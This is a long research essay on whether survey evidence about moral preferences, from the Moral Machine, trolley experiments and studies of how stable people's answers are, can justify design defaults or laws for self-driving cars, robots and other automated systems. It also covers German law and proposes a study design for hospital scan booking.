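There is much better evidence that countries agree on the direction of a preference than that they agree on its strength. Two countries agree on direction if, for example, people in both tend to favour the young over the old. They agree on strength if people in both also give age about the same importance.

For some decisions, it is enough to know which option people prefer, even if the strength of that preference varies between countries. The preference for humans over pets is weaker in the Southern cluster, but people there still favour the human. If a car must hit either a dog or a person and nothing else is at stake, a developer could therefore use the same default behaviour everywhere.

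When two preferences conflict, the default also requires countries to agree on how strong each one is. Suppose a car must hit either one child or three elderly people. In one country, the AMCE is 0.6 for saving more people and 0.4 for saving the young, and in another the figures are reversed. If we treat the AMCEs as rough weights, the first country would save the three elderly people and the second would save the child, even though both favour saving more people and saving the young. Both figures are within the range that the Moral Machine paper plots, but the difference between them is within the margin of error for a country with 101 players. A developer comparing two small samples could therefore mistake noise for a moral disagreement, or overlook a real one.

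A yes-or-no rule that allowed pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley would similarly have majority support in some countries and not in others. People in all 42 countries found pushing harder to accept than diverting the trolley, but average support for pushing was 51% and varied considerably between countries.

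## Do answers to stories match what people do, and do they last?

Nearly all the results so far come from people who answered questions about imagined events, usually only once. Those answers are a weak guide to what people do. People approve of self-driving cars that they would rather not buy, and their choices in written dilemmas only modestly predict what they do when someone will feel real pain. When researchers ask a hard question again within two weeks, up to one in five answers changes. Researchers know much less about how attitudes to machines change over years.

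### A car for other people

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with about 1,900 Americans from Mechanical Turk. In the first, 76% said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians would be saved, and only 23% wanted the car to sacrifice its passenger for a single pedestrian.

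In the third survey, people imagined themselves in the car. They rated the sacrifice as fairly moral even when they imagined a family member beside them. But their median likelihood of buying such a car was 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protects its passengers.

The fourth survey shows the gap most directly, because the same people judged the same car on the same scale. They divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. Killing the passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a program for other people's cars, and only 33 as a program for a car to buy. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without a law requiring cars to minimise deaths and 21 with one.

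These answers are consistent. Someone can admire people who donate a kidney to a stranger without donating one themselves. But if researchers ask only which car is more moral, they will overestimate how many people want to ride in it.

The size of the gap also depends on who is in the car. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) notes that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred to buy the car that minimises deaths. It adds that cars carry fewer than 1.5 people on average, so most drivers travel alone. That may not help a manufacturer much, since a parent who drives to work alone still has to choose one car for both the commute and the school run.

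These surveys compared two kinds of hypothetical answer, since nobody in them bought anything. Bonnefon and colleagues also warned that the gap reflected opinion at the start of a public debate and might not last.

### Five mice or one

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn et al. (2018) tested what people do when the harm seems real. They showed students at Ghent University two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No shock came, but the students learned this only afterwards.

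Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did nothing. Of another 83 who only read about the cages, 34% said they would do nothing (p = 0.017). The real situation therefore seems to have made people more willing to sacrifice one to spare many.

All the students had also rated ten written dilemmas. These ratings predicted what the second group said they would do about the mice, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no link. They did not significantly predict what the first group actually did, with an odds ratio of 1.35. Bostyn et al. concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

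Evans and Brandt (2019) objected that the study had not directly tested whether the two odds ratios differed. When they ran that test, they found no significant difference. The published figures also imply a margin of error of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the 1.35, which includes 2.14. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) conceded that the study was too small to settle this point.

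The two groups also differed in timing. The students who faced the cages had rated the written dilemmas one or two weeks earlier, while the second group apparently did everything in one sitting, which would make the second group's answers more consistent. The researchers had also planned to fill the real-life group first and use whoever remained for comparison, so assignment may not have been random.

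Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) worried in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* that the deception had made students suspicious. On average, the students put the chance of no shock at 55%, so many had doubts. But most felt very uncomfortable, and the results were similar without the 12 who were certain that the mice were safe. Colman's group had run experiments with real consequences too, including one about meals for children, and some of the results differed from those with the mice. Bostyn and Roets suggest that taking away a benefit may feel different from causing pain.

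### Real pain and real money

Bostyn's group later replaced the mice with people. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants decided whether two people would receive a painful electric shock or a third person would instead. The shocks were safe but real. According to the abstract, answers to written dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

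Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to share the pain more fairly. A written dilemma with no earlier round can't reveal this concern. When Paulo and colleagues asked about self-driving cars, alternating between kinds of victim was the least popular of three impartial rules, yet many people in the shock experiment alternated after watching someone suffer.

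*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used a trolley problem with real money. The trolley would destroy some participants' $1 bonuses unless the decision-maker diverted it towards the bonuses of others. The 301 decision-makers had answered ordinary trolley questions four to five years earlier, and those answers significantly predicted their new choices. However, about 80% of them came from the top or bottom quarter of an earlier personality ranking, and such an unusual mix can make the link look stronger than it is among the general public.

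| Study | What was at stake | People who made the real choice | Did written answers predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostyn et al. | Supposed shocks to mice | 192 | No clear link |
| *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* | Real shocks to people | 794 | Yes, modestly |
| Dickinson | Other people's $1 bonuses | 301 | Yes, after four to five years |

The two larger studies suggest that written answers are at least somewhat related to behaviour. But personality traits that predict written answers may not predict real choices. In the mouse experiment, students with more psychopathic traits favoured the utilitarian option in their written answers but were no more likely to press the button. Dickinson's earlier findings about personality and hypothetical choices mostly did not hold for choices involving money.

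This research matters less for the robot experiments than it first appears, because people who read about the mine train judged what a robot did and weren't asked to throw the switch themselves. According to Bostyn and Roets, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang made a similar point about the mouse study, arguing that written dilemmas can still reveal how people judge others. A real-life equivalent of the mine train experiment would ask people about a robot whose decision had just hurt someone. In Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis, the difference in responsibility between humans and machines was smaller in the few studies where people dealt with the machine directly, which hints at what such an experiment might find.

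### Virtual roads and a robot adviser

Virtual reality lets researchers make a dilemma vivid without hurting anyone. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, had people drive a virtual car towards groups of human-like figures. Drivers generally spared the larger group. Other features, such as the figures' ages, had limited influence, whereas in the Moral Machine age mattered almost as much as number. This difference may arise because drivers can compare group sizes more easily than ages, or because people want a car to follow a different rule from their own.

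Bostyn et al. cite other virtual-reality experiments in which people chose the utilitarian option more often than they did in written dilemmas. This agrees with the result for the mice, though people in virtual reality knew the victims were not real.

*Robots in the moral loop* (2025) made the relationship with the machine more realistic instead. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a simulated command centre with an adviser who helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets. Forty-one cadets had a robot adviser with a lifelike face, and the other 21 had a human adviser. Each cadet then read a story about a war and chose among five options, which ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians.

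The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians. In response, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by a robot and 10 of the 21 advised by a human changed their answers. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answers again. Sixteen returned to their original answers.

The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, but with so few cadets the margin of error for the difference is about 26 percentage points either way. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice. Still, every change after the second recommendation was toward that recommendation, which answering repeatedly is unlikely to produce on its own.

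People's stated aversion to machine advice doesn't guarantee that they will ignore it. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants, which found an aversion to moral advice from AI and a particular dislike of utilitarian advice from any source. Some cadets expressed the same distrust, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet about half of the cadets with a robot moved towards its utilitarian recommendation. However, their final decision was still about a written story, so the lives at stake were less realistic than their experience with the adviser.

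### Asking the same person again

If people's answers change from day to day, one survey may not capture what they think. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's answers about kidney transplants change. Participants chose which of two patients should receive the only kidney. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list and expected years of life gained. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise.

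The researchers defined stability as how often a person made their usual choice between a given pair of patients. Someone who picked the same patient in eight sessions out of ten was 80% stable. In the larger of the two studies, which analysed responses from 52 people, stability was at least 99% for pairs on which nearly everyone agreed and 86% to 88% for pairs that divided opinion. Only five people made the same choice every time for all six pairs.

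It would be easy to conclude that about 13% of answers to hard questions change, but that understates how often two answers from the same person differ. If someone chooses their usual patient a share *s* of the time, the chance that two of their answers disagree is:

2 × *s* × (1 − *s*)

The published figures imply that a person's two answers to the same hard question differed about 17% to 20% of the time. Someone who gives their usual answer 80% of the time would give two different answers 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%, of the time. The average has to account for differences between people, because some never changed their answer and others were split almost evenly. In trolley-type dilemmas, according to Boerstler and colleagues, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found in 2023 that 8% to 20% of participants changed their minds about whether someone should make the sacrifice.

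Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the kidney experiment with more people and eight features per patient. Of the 1,410 people who took part, they analysed 404 who completed three to five sessions and passed the attention checks. On average, 6% to 20% of answers differed from a person's usual choice, depending on the pair of patients. The true figures may be higher, because people who came back and paid attention were probably more careful than the rest.

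Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people's answers varied. In both projects, people wavered most when the two patients were almost equally deserving by their own standards, and in the 2024 study they tended to take longer over answers that broke with their usual choice. Some may have been willing to accept either patient, so their answers could vary without any change in their views.

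Neither project asked people to judge a machine, so the results don't show how often someone who blames a robot would still blame it a few days later. That probably also depends on how hard the case is.

### Training a system on one round of answers

Developers can train a program to predict whom a person would choose and then use it to help allocate kidneys. If they collect answers only once, even a program that reproduced those answers perfectly would fail to match the same person's choices on another day in up to a fifth of hard cases. A program that always predicted each person's usual choice would still be wrong about one time in seven or eight in those cases. Both programs would almost always be right in easy cases.

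A program learns the most about a person's values from choices between closely matched patients, which are unfortunately also the answers most likely to change. If one patient is better on every feature, the choice reveals little about how much the person values waiting time compared with years of life.

Keswani and colleagues measured the effect by training several kinds of model. Models trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose repeated answers and pattern of choices were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference was 5 points. Among the unstable people, errors also increased with time since training in three of four tests, and the fourth fell just short of statistical significance.

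Boerstler and colleagues compared models trained on different sessions to see whether people agree with themselves more than with others. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on 73%, a difference the researchers found surprisingly small. This may be partly because each single-session model was trained on only about 60 answers, while the models used to compare different people were trained on all of their sessions. Even when the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, models of different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs.

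For a system based on the average of many people, wavering is less of a problem. Suppose that 60% of people usually favour patient A, and everyone departs from their usual choice 14% of the time:

- A's share of the choices: 0.60 × 0.86 + 0.40 × 0.14 ≈ 0.57

When people's answers waver at random, a majority looks smaller than it is but remains a majority. Such wavering could make the Moral Machine's preferences look weaker than they are, but it couldn't create a preference for the young.

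This reassurance fails if people change in the same direction. The more stable half of Keswani and colleagues' participants tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have got tired and taken shortcuts, or worked out what mattered to them. A developer should probably ignore the later answers in the first case and prefer them in the second, but can't tell which it was from the choices alone.

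### Do the answers from 2015 still hold?

The best-known experiments took place between 2015 and 2020, when most participants had to imagine a machine that could make moral decisions. A few later results allow rough comparisons. The share of people who said that the robot in the mine train story could switch the train was 73.5% in 2015 and 71.1% in Chen and Xie's 2025 experiment. The 2015 sample was so small that the true share could have risen or fallen by about ten points between the two experiments. The two samples also came from different online panels.

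Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann (2025), in *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, repeated part of the Moral Machine with 34 people in a German laboratory. Like the original participants, they preferred to save humans over pets, more people over fewer, and pedestrians over passengers. They did not significantly prefer the car to stay in its lane (p = 0.36). But that was the weakest preference in the original, and a study of 34 people would usually miss an effect so small. The experiment did not test the more controversial preferences for saving young or high-status people.

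Studies more recent than Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper still find aversion to machine moral decisions. They include the Kent studies, Laakasuo and colleagues' work on euthanasia, and research on fear of AI judges in 20 countries. But these studies used different questions and participants, so they can't show whether the aversion has become stronger or weaker.

Kramer and colleagues' finding about familiarity is some reason to expect opposition to machine moral decisions to weaken, but they measured familiarity by asking whether people had heard of computers making a particular kind of decision. Asking a chatbot for recipes every day doesn't make someone familiar with AI deciding who gets parole. People who like AI are also more likely to use it, so a survey that finds more acceptance among frequent users can't show by itself that use changed their minds.

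The same question may not measure the same thing ten years later. The original mine train text left readers to picture the robot for themselves, and a reader in 2026 may picture a chatbot. If readers in 2026 blame the robot less than readers did in 2015, people may have become more lenient towards machines, or they may be picturing a different kind of machine. Comparisons between countries have the same problem of measurement invariance.

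The 2015 survey answers about buying cars are probably the most likely to be out of date. People were predicting how they would shop for a product not yet on sale, and experience with such cars could change their fears about them. The preference for saving more lives is more likely to hold, since it also appears in experiments about human decisions, in virtual driving and in the 2025 laboratory study.

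## Can public answers justify a design default or a law?

Experiments can show what people think, but even a replicated result cannot show that machines should act on it. Even if the preference for sparing the young had held up in a probability sample, across many different stories, with an option to ignore age and in a repeat ten years later, a government would still need a reason to make cars act on it. So would a developer choosing a design default, which is the behaviour built into a system unless a user or a rule changes it.

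### From a survey to a rule

An argument for following the public needs at least four steps:

1. The experiments measure what people think machines should do.
2. Those views are stable, and people outside the experiments share them.
3. The public's view has authority over how machines should behave.
4. Machines should therefore behave as the public thinks they should.

The first two steps are empirical, and how well they hold depends on the preference. They hold fairly well for saving more lives. The first step fails for gender and social status, because most people wanted cars to ignore both when they had that option. The evidence on age is mixed.

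The third step is normative, meaning it concerns what ought to happen. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers skip this step when they use survey data as a proxy for moral facts. If a program makes the same choice as the majority in 90% of dilemmas, that figure doesn't show whether the majority is right.

"Authority" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the public decides, that its view is one reason among several, or only that officials should know its view before they decide. The fourth step follows only if "authority" has the first meaning.

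### Why would the public's view count?

One possible reason to base a design default or a law on public answers is that large groups may be good at finding the right answer. Suppose that a question has a right answer and that each person independently has the same chance of finding it. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that the majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows if that chance is above one half, and less reliable if it is below.

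| People voting | Majority is right if each person has a 55% chance | Majority is right if each person has a 45% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Researchers can't tell from a survey which column applies, because they would already need to know the right answer. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* that many views now regarded as prejudice, such as the belief that women should be subordinate, once had wide and sometimes almost universal support. People's answers also aren't independent if the same drawing of a homeless person sways them all in the same direction.

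A second, democratic reason is that people who have to live with a rule should arguably have a say in it, whether or not they are good judges. Savulescu and colleagues think public support counts in favour of a policy, though other reasons can outweigh it. They add that an unpopular law can still be legitimate if the public took part in making it, for instance by electing the legislators. A survey is a poor substitute for that process. The Moral Machine's players volunteered, and they could click through its dilemmas without hearing anyone defend the other choice.

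The third reason is practical. Awad and colleagues argue that even if ethicists agreed on how cars should behave, their work would be useless if citizens disagreed and refused to use the cars. This argument works even if the public is wrong, but it requires survey answers to predict behaviour, and they predict it only modestly. Awad and colleagues also say a strong backlash is inevitable when a self-driving car sacrifices children. Their experiment did not test this. Choosing between two deaths on a screen is different from reading about a real crash. People were also outraged by cars programmed to kill a particular group.

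Opinion may also change once a law exists, so legislators can't rely on opinion beforehand to predict opinion afterward. Huang (2019), in *Law's Halo and the Moral Machine*, describes earlier evidence that knowing the law can influence people's intuitions about the standard trolley problem. In Caro-Burnett and Kaneko's experiment, by contrast, an imposed policy made opponents of AI decisions more hostile to those decisions.

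### Informing policymakers or binding them

Awad and colleagues don't defend the fourth step. They want policymakers to be "if not responsive, at least cognizant" of moral preferences in their countries. They think a government that gives children no special protection should be ready to explain why and to deal with the reaction. They hoped the Moral Machine would encourage governments to hold public consultations. In *Your (Future) Car's Moral Compass*, published in Behavioral Scientist, the team repeated that the preferences people report don't necessarily make for wise or just policy.

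Dewitt, Fischhoff and Sahlin (2019) state their position in the title of their letter to *Nature*, *'Moral machine' experiment is no basis for policymaking*. Taken literally, that position is compatible with what Awad and colleagues ask for, since officials can know about a result without basing a policy on it.

Nagler and Helbing (2018) doubt that this distinction will survive in politics. They warn that such results may push politicians to follow popular votes, and they say that car manufacturers already pay attention to opinion polls. A proposal described by LaCroix gives some support to this worry. Three of the Moral Machine's authors co-wrote a 2018 paper, with Noothigattu as first author, that proposes a voting-based system for ethical decisions. Where no agreed principles exist, the proposed system would use the public's answers to determine a machine's decisions, by "aggregating people's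 opinions on ethical dilemmas", rather than only to inform policymakers.

### Objections from ethics and law

Savulescu and colleagues quote the philosopher John Harris, who calls the Moral Machine work "useless" and the idea that sampled preferences might decide who lives "outrageous". They agree that preferences shouldn't settle the matter, but reply that moral theory can't simply replace preferences, because theories conflict.

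Moral theories disagree about the classic trolley problem. A utilitarian would divert the trolley, killing one person to save five, while some philosophers who believe in strict moral duties would refuse. A strict egalitarian might toss a coin to give all six people an equal chance of survival. Moral theories also depend partly on philosophers' intuitions about particular cases, and changes in wording can influence philosophers too. If officials ignored the public completely, they would often be relying on the intuitions of a much smaller and less typical group.

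A legal objection is harder to answer. The European Convention on Human Rights requires the law to protect everyone's right to life and prohibits discrimination in the enjoyment of that right. Critics infer that a state may not let manufacturers program cars to sacrifice one category of people, whatever the majority prefers. Human rights exist partly to protect people from majorities, so finding a bigger majority in a better survey would not answer the objection. The objection has less force against a rule that saves the larger group, because such a rule can be applied without valuing anyone's life less.

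Survey data may not help a manufacturer much in a negligence case either. Courts often ask what a reasonable person would have done. In *Healthcare at Home v Common Services Agency*, a 2014 dispute over a public contract, the UK Supreme Court explained that this is a legal standard for the court to apply, so a party can't prove it by calling reasonable people as witnesses. A manufacturer that had followed the Moral Machine's results would probably face the same difficulty if it cited them as proof that it had acted reasonably.

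### One crash or every crash

In *Why the moral machine is a monster*, Jaques objects to the question players are asked. They decide what one car should do once, but an algorithm is a policy that applies to every car running it. Jaques thinks people should instead ask what kind of world the policy would create.

Suppose that 1,000 times a year, a self-driving car has to hit and kill either a child or an elderly person. If the cars choose at random, about 500 children and 500 elderly people die. If they always spare the child, 1,000 elderly people die and no children do. The policy doubles the number of elderly people who die, even though each dilemma looks like a choice between one life and another.

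Jaques imagines a supermarket car park where children run around safely and the elderly are "almost certain to be run over". That is exaggerated, because the rule would apply only when a car could not avoid hitting someone, which should be rare at parking speeds. Two of Jaques's other examples are more convincing. If cars always swerved onto the pavement to avoid people in the road, pedestrians would be safer walking in the road. And giving jaywalkers less protection would in effect impose a death penalty for a minor offence.

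The Moral Machine's players also can't redesign the street. Jaques points out that a city can install guardrails, improve drivers' and cars' view of crossings, or put more crossings where people need them. A planner who considers only the two outcomes on the screen may overlook these options.

Jaques's argument is a good reason not to turn individual choices directly into rules. It is a weaker objection to surveys in general, because researchers can ask about policies. Bigman and Gray, for example, asked which kind of car should be allowed. Chen and Xie's results suggest that the difference between individual choices and policies can matter, since approval fell when their story mentioned the robot's programmers.

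### Testing preferences against ethical theories

Savulescu and colleagues propose a middle course, which they call collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It adapts a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, in which a person adjusts their general principles and their judgments about cases until the two agree. In their version, the judgments come from the public, and policymakers compare them with several ethical theories. Groups such as citizens' juries can discuss the issues first.

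Before making the comparison, researchers screen the survey data. They check that the sample represents the population, that people understood the question and had time to think, and that irrelevant changes in wording or order don't alter the results. Where possible, they also compare answers with behaviour. Savulescu and colleagues give the example of prenatal diagnosis: fewer than 45% of pregnant women in surveys say they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who receive one do so. (The two groups may differ in other ways, so this is not a pure test of whether people do what they say.)

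The case for acting on a preference is stronger if more theories support it. Savulescu and colleagues consider three:

| Preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | Resists sacrificing some people for others | Supports | Supports |
| Young over old | Opposes | Supports | Probably supports |
| Women over men | Opposes | Gives no reason for it | Opposes |

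Kantians emphasise the equal dignity of each person, and utilitarians aim for the greatest total well-being. The version of contractualism used here recommends the rule people would choose if they didn't know who they would be in the crash. Someone with an equal chance of being any of five people, four on one side and one on the other, would choose to save the four, because that gives them an 80% chance of survival instead of 20%.

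On this method, policymakers should ignore the preference for women, however popular, because none of the three theories supports it. Age is harder because some theories support the widespread preference and others reject it, and Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready way to settle such cases. Their method therefore works best for cases that were already fairly easy.

They also screen the Moral Machine's data too leniently. They argue that the huge sample reduces concern about self-selection, but sample size alone doesn't correct for it. They report no difference between players who used pictures and players who used written descriptions, whereas Awad and colleagues found larger effects among those who opened the descriptions. With stricter screening, they would also have checked whether players could reject a feature altogether.

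Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov are more sceptical about using public opinion where people reasonably disagree. According to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), a summary of their paper by the research group MINT, they examine three ways of giving AI systems values: crowdsourcing, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model towards answers that people rate highly), and constitutional AI (training a model to follow a written set of principles). They argue that none of these provides enough justification or political legitimacy for a morally controversial output.

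Savulescu and colleagues, by contrast, would give public attitudes more weight where disagreement is reasonable than where ethicists agree. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Savulescu and colleagues leave the final decision to policymakers. Suppose 60% of people favour one side and the other 40% have good reasons to disagree. The majority doesn't prove the minority wrong, but it may give elected officials a reason to choose its side. A private company has no comparable mandate to build the majority's answer into a product.

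### What Germany did

The German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report commissioned by the federal transport minister, set out the first official guidelines for these dilemmas. The commission's fourteen members included philosophers, lawyers, theologians, engineers and consumer advocates. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life, as the Moral Machine's players did. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender or physical condition. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, commission member Christoph Lütge said the reason for this prohibition was that human dignity is inviolable.

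The commission did not overrule the Moral Machine's findings, because it reported in June 2017, more than a year before their publication. German legislators passed a law on autonomous driving in 2021, when the findings were well known, and still kept the ban. The government's bill, published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, sets three requirements for a car's accident-avoidance system:

- It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
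- If harm is unavoidable, it must consider the importance of what is at risk, with human life as the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not give them different weights based on personal features.

Sesing (2021) quotes the same requirements from the Road Traffic Act, as amended by the new law. The explanatory notes to the bill base the ban on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and the right to life, and on the commission's recommendations. They cite no surveys on this point. Elsewhere, the notes give public acceptance as a reason to include a safety declaration in the car's manual. The government evidently cared whether people would trust the cars, but did not use public opinion to decide whom the cars should protect.

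Awad and colleagues described the German rule on age as a clear clash with public preferences. The clash may be smaller than they thought, since many people, when given the option, want cars to ignore age.

The rules are less clear about whether the number of victims should count. Rule 9 also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the Moral Machine team calls these two statements contradictory and suggests that experts could use public preferences as a tiebreaker in such cases.

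The two statements do not necessarily contradict each other. Adopting a general rule before anyone knows who the victims will be can lower the risk for everyone, which is different from deciding in a particular crash that one identified person should die to save two others. But a car that follows the general rule will still sometimes kill one person to save two, so it is unclear how much the distinction helps the engineer.

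In Germany, the constitution may limit the use of a tiebreaker. In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, a member of the commission responded to the Moral Machine by recalling a case about a hijacked plane, in which the Constitutional Court rejected the argument that the state may sacrifice the passengers to save more people on the ground. The member thought legislators would have to treat dilemmas on the road the same way. If so, a German law might not be allowed to follow even the preference for saving more people, which has the best experimental support of any preference between human victims. The 2021 ban doesn't settle this, because the number of people in a group is not a personal feature.

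### From car crashes to robots that help

Researchers have also used the Moral Machine to test language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) mentions one study that compared models with human preferences in English and another that used ten languages. Both studies were about self-driving cars, like the original Moral Machine. Ng and Kasneci instead asked whom a robot should help first.

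Ng and Kasneci put nine scenarios to four language models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and collected 57,600 decisions. In one scenario, a hotel robot can first evacuate either three wheelchair users or one. In another, a care robot has to give a rehabilitation session to either a chief executive or a homeless patient. Ng and Kasneci then tested whether the models' choices varied between the United States, China, Japan and Mexico in the same order as the Moral Machine's results. The match was nearly twice as good for decisions in English and Spanish as for those in Chinese and Japanese, and changing the instructions did not reliably improve it.

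The comparison uses a score that places each country between the lowest and highest AMCE among 117 countries:

score = (country's AMCE − lowest AMCE) / (highest AMCE − lowest AMCE)

On saving more people, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan 0.00. Japan's score means that its players' preference for the larger group was the weakest of the 117, not that they were indifferent to how many people were saved. Like the standardised scores behind the three country clusters, these scores can make small differences look large.

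Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that deciding whom to help differs from deciding whom to kill. They assume only that countries keep roughly the same order when the stakes change. This is a weaker assumption than that preferences stay equally strong, but it still needs testing. Someone might save a child in a crash because the child has more years to live, but that reason would not apply to letting a child go first at a help desk.

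They also say that the scores describe preferences and don't prescribe what a robot should do. Yet they recommend tests of this kind as a "gate" before deployment, alongside protections for people's rights. If developers must pass the test to release a robot, they will in practice have to aim for high scores. A model that ignored social status in every country would do badly at tracking differences between countries, but people tend to want cars to ignore status when they can say so directly. A robot could therefore fail the test on status by doing what people say they want.

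In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) makes a related criticism of AI training in general. Developers often assume that a system that matches people's preferences also matches their values, but preferences may be fleeting, poorly informed or adapted to hardship. Averaging them can also hide differences that matter. For example, nurses may emphasise care for the whole patient while physicians emphasise accurate diagnosis, and a system trained on their combined preferences might serve neither group well. Li favours having the people affected help find suitable norms for each setting.

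If developers don't ask the public, their own views may become the default. Li describes a 2024 study by Bergman and others that asked people from historically disadvantaged groups in the United States what rules AI should follow. Their rules differed from those of developers. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, also report differences between the public and experts. These differences are a reason to find out what the public thinks before setting a default, though they don't show who is right.

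### Four uses, from the least demanding to the most

A company that only wants to anticipate objections needs the least evidence. An unrepresentative sample or a one-sided question can still reveal a concern, and a false alarm leads to little more than some extra thought. Existing experiments are good enough for this purpose. A manufacturer could learn from them, for example, that adding a manual mode may shift blame onto its customers.

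Choosing questions for a public debate takes somewhat better evidence. Researchers need to hear from the people a decision would affect, and to check that apparent disagreements aren't just confusion about the wording. Contradictory results can also be useful. The dispute over age suggests that a citizens' jury should first discuss whether cars may consider age at all, and then whom they should spare. Older people and people in countries the experiments have barely covered might raise questions researchers haven't thought of.

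For a reversible default, a developer needs to know what most affected people prefer when they can also reject both options, and whether that preference holds when the story changes. The default must also respect people's rights. A diagnostic program that has to choose between a quick answer and an explainable one is a good candidate, because a hospital can change the setting if patients or doctors dislike it. Researchers have studied such choices much less than crashes. A software update can change a crash default, but it can't undo deaths that the old version caused. Letting each owner choose the setting wouldn't solve this either. Savulescu and colleagues expect that owners would protect themselves and their families at the expense of people outside the car.

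A binding rule needs the most support. It may last for years, so people's views should be stable enough to justify it, although legislators can plan to revisit it. The German law, for example, requires the transport ministry to evaluate how it works in practice. Machines must also be able to follow the rule. LaCroix recalls that before a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, its software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a person and another object. A car that makes such mistakes can't reliably give priority to children.

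Legislators would also have to defend the third step of the argument by explaining why the public's view should settle the matter. They could avoid this by giving reasons that don't depend on a survey, as the German government did when it appealed to human dignity. A rule that cars should save a person rather than a pet is easy to justify with or without surveys. Good survey evidence supports a rule to save the larger group, but that rule may conflict with the constitution in some countries. A rule to spare the young fails at the first step, because researchers have not yet established whether most people want cars to consider age.

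## What would better evidence look like?

A reversible default needs less support than a law, so it is a good place to try a stronger study. Earlier experiments each fixed one or two problems. For instance, Bigman and Gray let people ask for equal treatment, and Keswani and colleagues asked the same people the same questions several times. A single study could combine these improvements, starting from a decision that a machine might really make.

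### A program that books hospital scans

Suppose a hospital wants a program to fill scanner appointments when patients cancel. Under the proposed default, the program gives each open appointment to the patient who would benefit most from an earlier scan, even if someone else has waited longer. The hospital can return to its current rule, first come, first served, at any time.

Participants read about two patients who could take the same appointment and choose one of four answers:

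- The program should choose the patient who would benefit most.
- The program should choose the patient who has waited longest.
- The program should treat both alike and draw lots.
- A machine should not decide this.

The researchers then ask anyone who gives the last answer which rule the program should follow if the hospital uses it anyway. Otherwise, they wouldn't learn which rule people who object to the machine prefer. The study has no version with a human booking clerk, because the hospital needs to know what people want the program to do, not whether they would judge a clerk differently.

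To avoid choosing only dramatic conflicts, the researchers draw 60 real cases at random from a year of booking records, ten from each of six countries (Brazil, Germany, India, Japan, Nigeria and the United States). They remove identifying details and describe each case in a few sentences. In each country, 1,200 people from a probability sample judge four stories each. A month later, the researchers invite them to judge the same four again.

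### Where these numbers come from

The hospital first has to decide how much support would change its mind. Suppose it would give up its present rule only if at least 55% of people preferred the new one. The smallest difference that matters is then 5 points above an even split. For 80% power, the standard error can be at most 5 / 2.8, or about 1.8 points. Its square is:

SE² = *τ*² / *S* + (*ω*² + *ε*² / *k*) / *N*

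*S* is the number of stories, *N* is the number of people in one country, and *k* is the number of stories each person judges. Three standard deviations describe how support varies: *τ* for differences between stories, *ω* for differences in people's general leanings, and *ε* for all other variation. The table assumes *τ* = 0.10, *ω*² = 0.06, *ε*² = 0.18 and *k* = 4.

| Stories | People needed per country |
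|---|---|
| 20 | No number is enough |
| 35 | 3,200 |
| 40 | 1,500 |
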